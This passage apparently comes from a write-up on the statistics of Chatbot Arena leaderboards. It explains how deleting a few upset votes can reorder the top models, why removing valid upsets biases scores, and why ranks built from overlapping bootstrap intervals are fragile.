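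The two influential votes in Chatbot Arena were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th. Deleting these votes moved it from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. (One sentence in the paper gives the original order the other way round.) Such losses have a large effect because they have low probability under the model. An upset differs from its expected value by nearly 1, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent.

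An upset can be a valid vote. A chatbot that beats a weak opponent 95% of the time should lose about one in 20 meetings, and deleting those losses would bias its score upwards. The deletion test can help find votes to inspect, but removing them because of their outcome causes the same kind of error as the HelpSteer3 filter.

Deleting a few comparisons can also change ranks based on bootstrap intervals. In some arenas, a chatbot that had been alone in first place no longer was. Any rule that turns intervals into ranks has this weakness, because a small change in the estimates can make two barely separated intervals overlap. Publishing the estimated difference between two chatbots, with an interval for that difference, avoids the problem.
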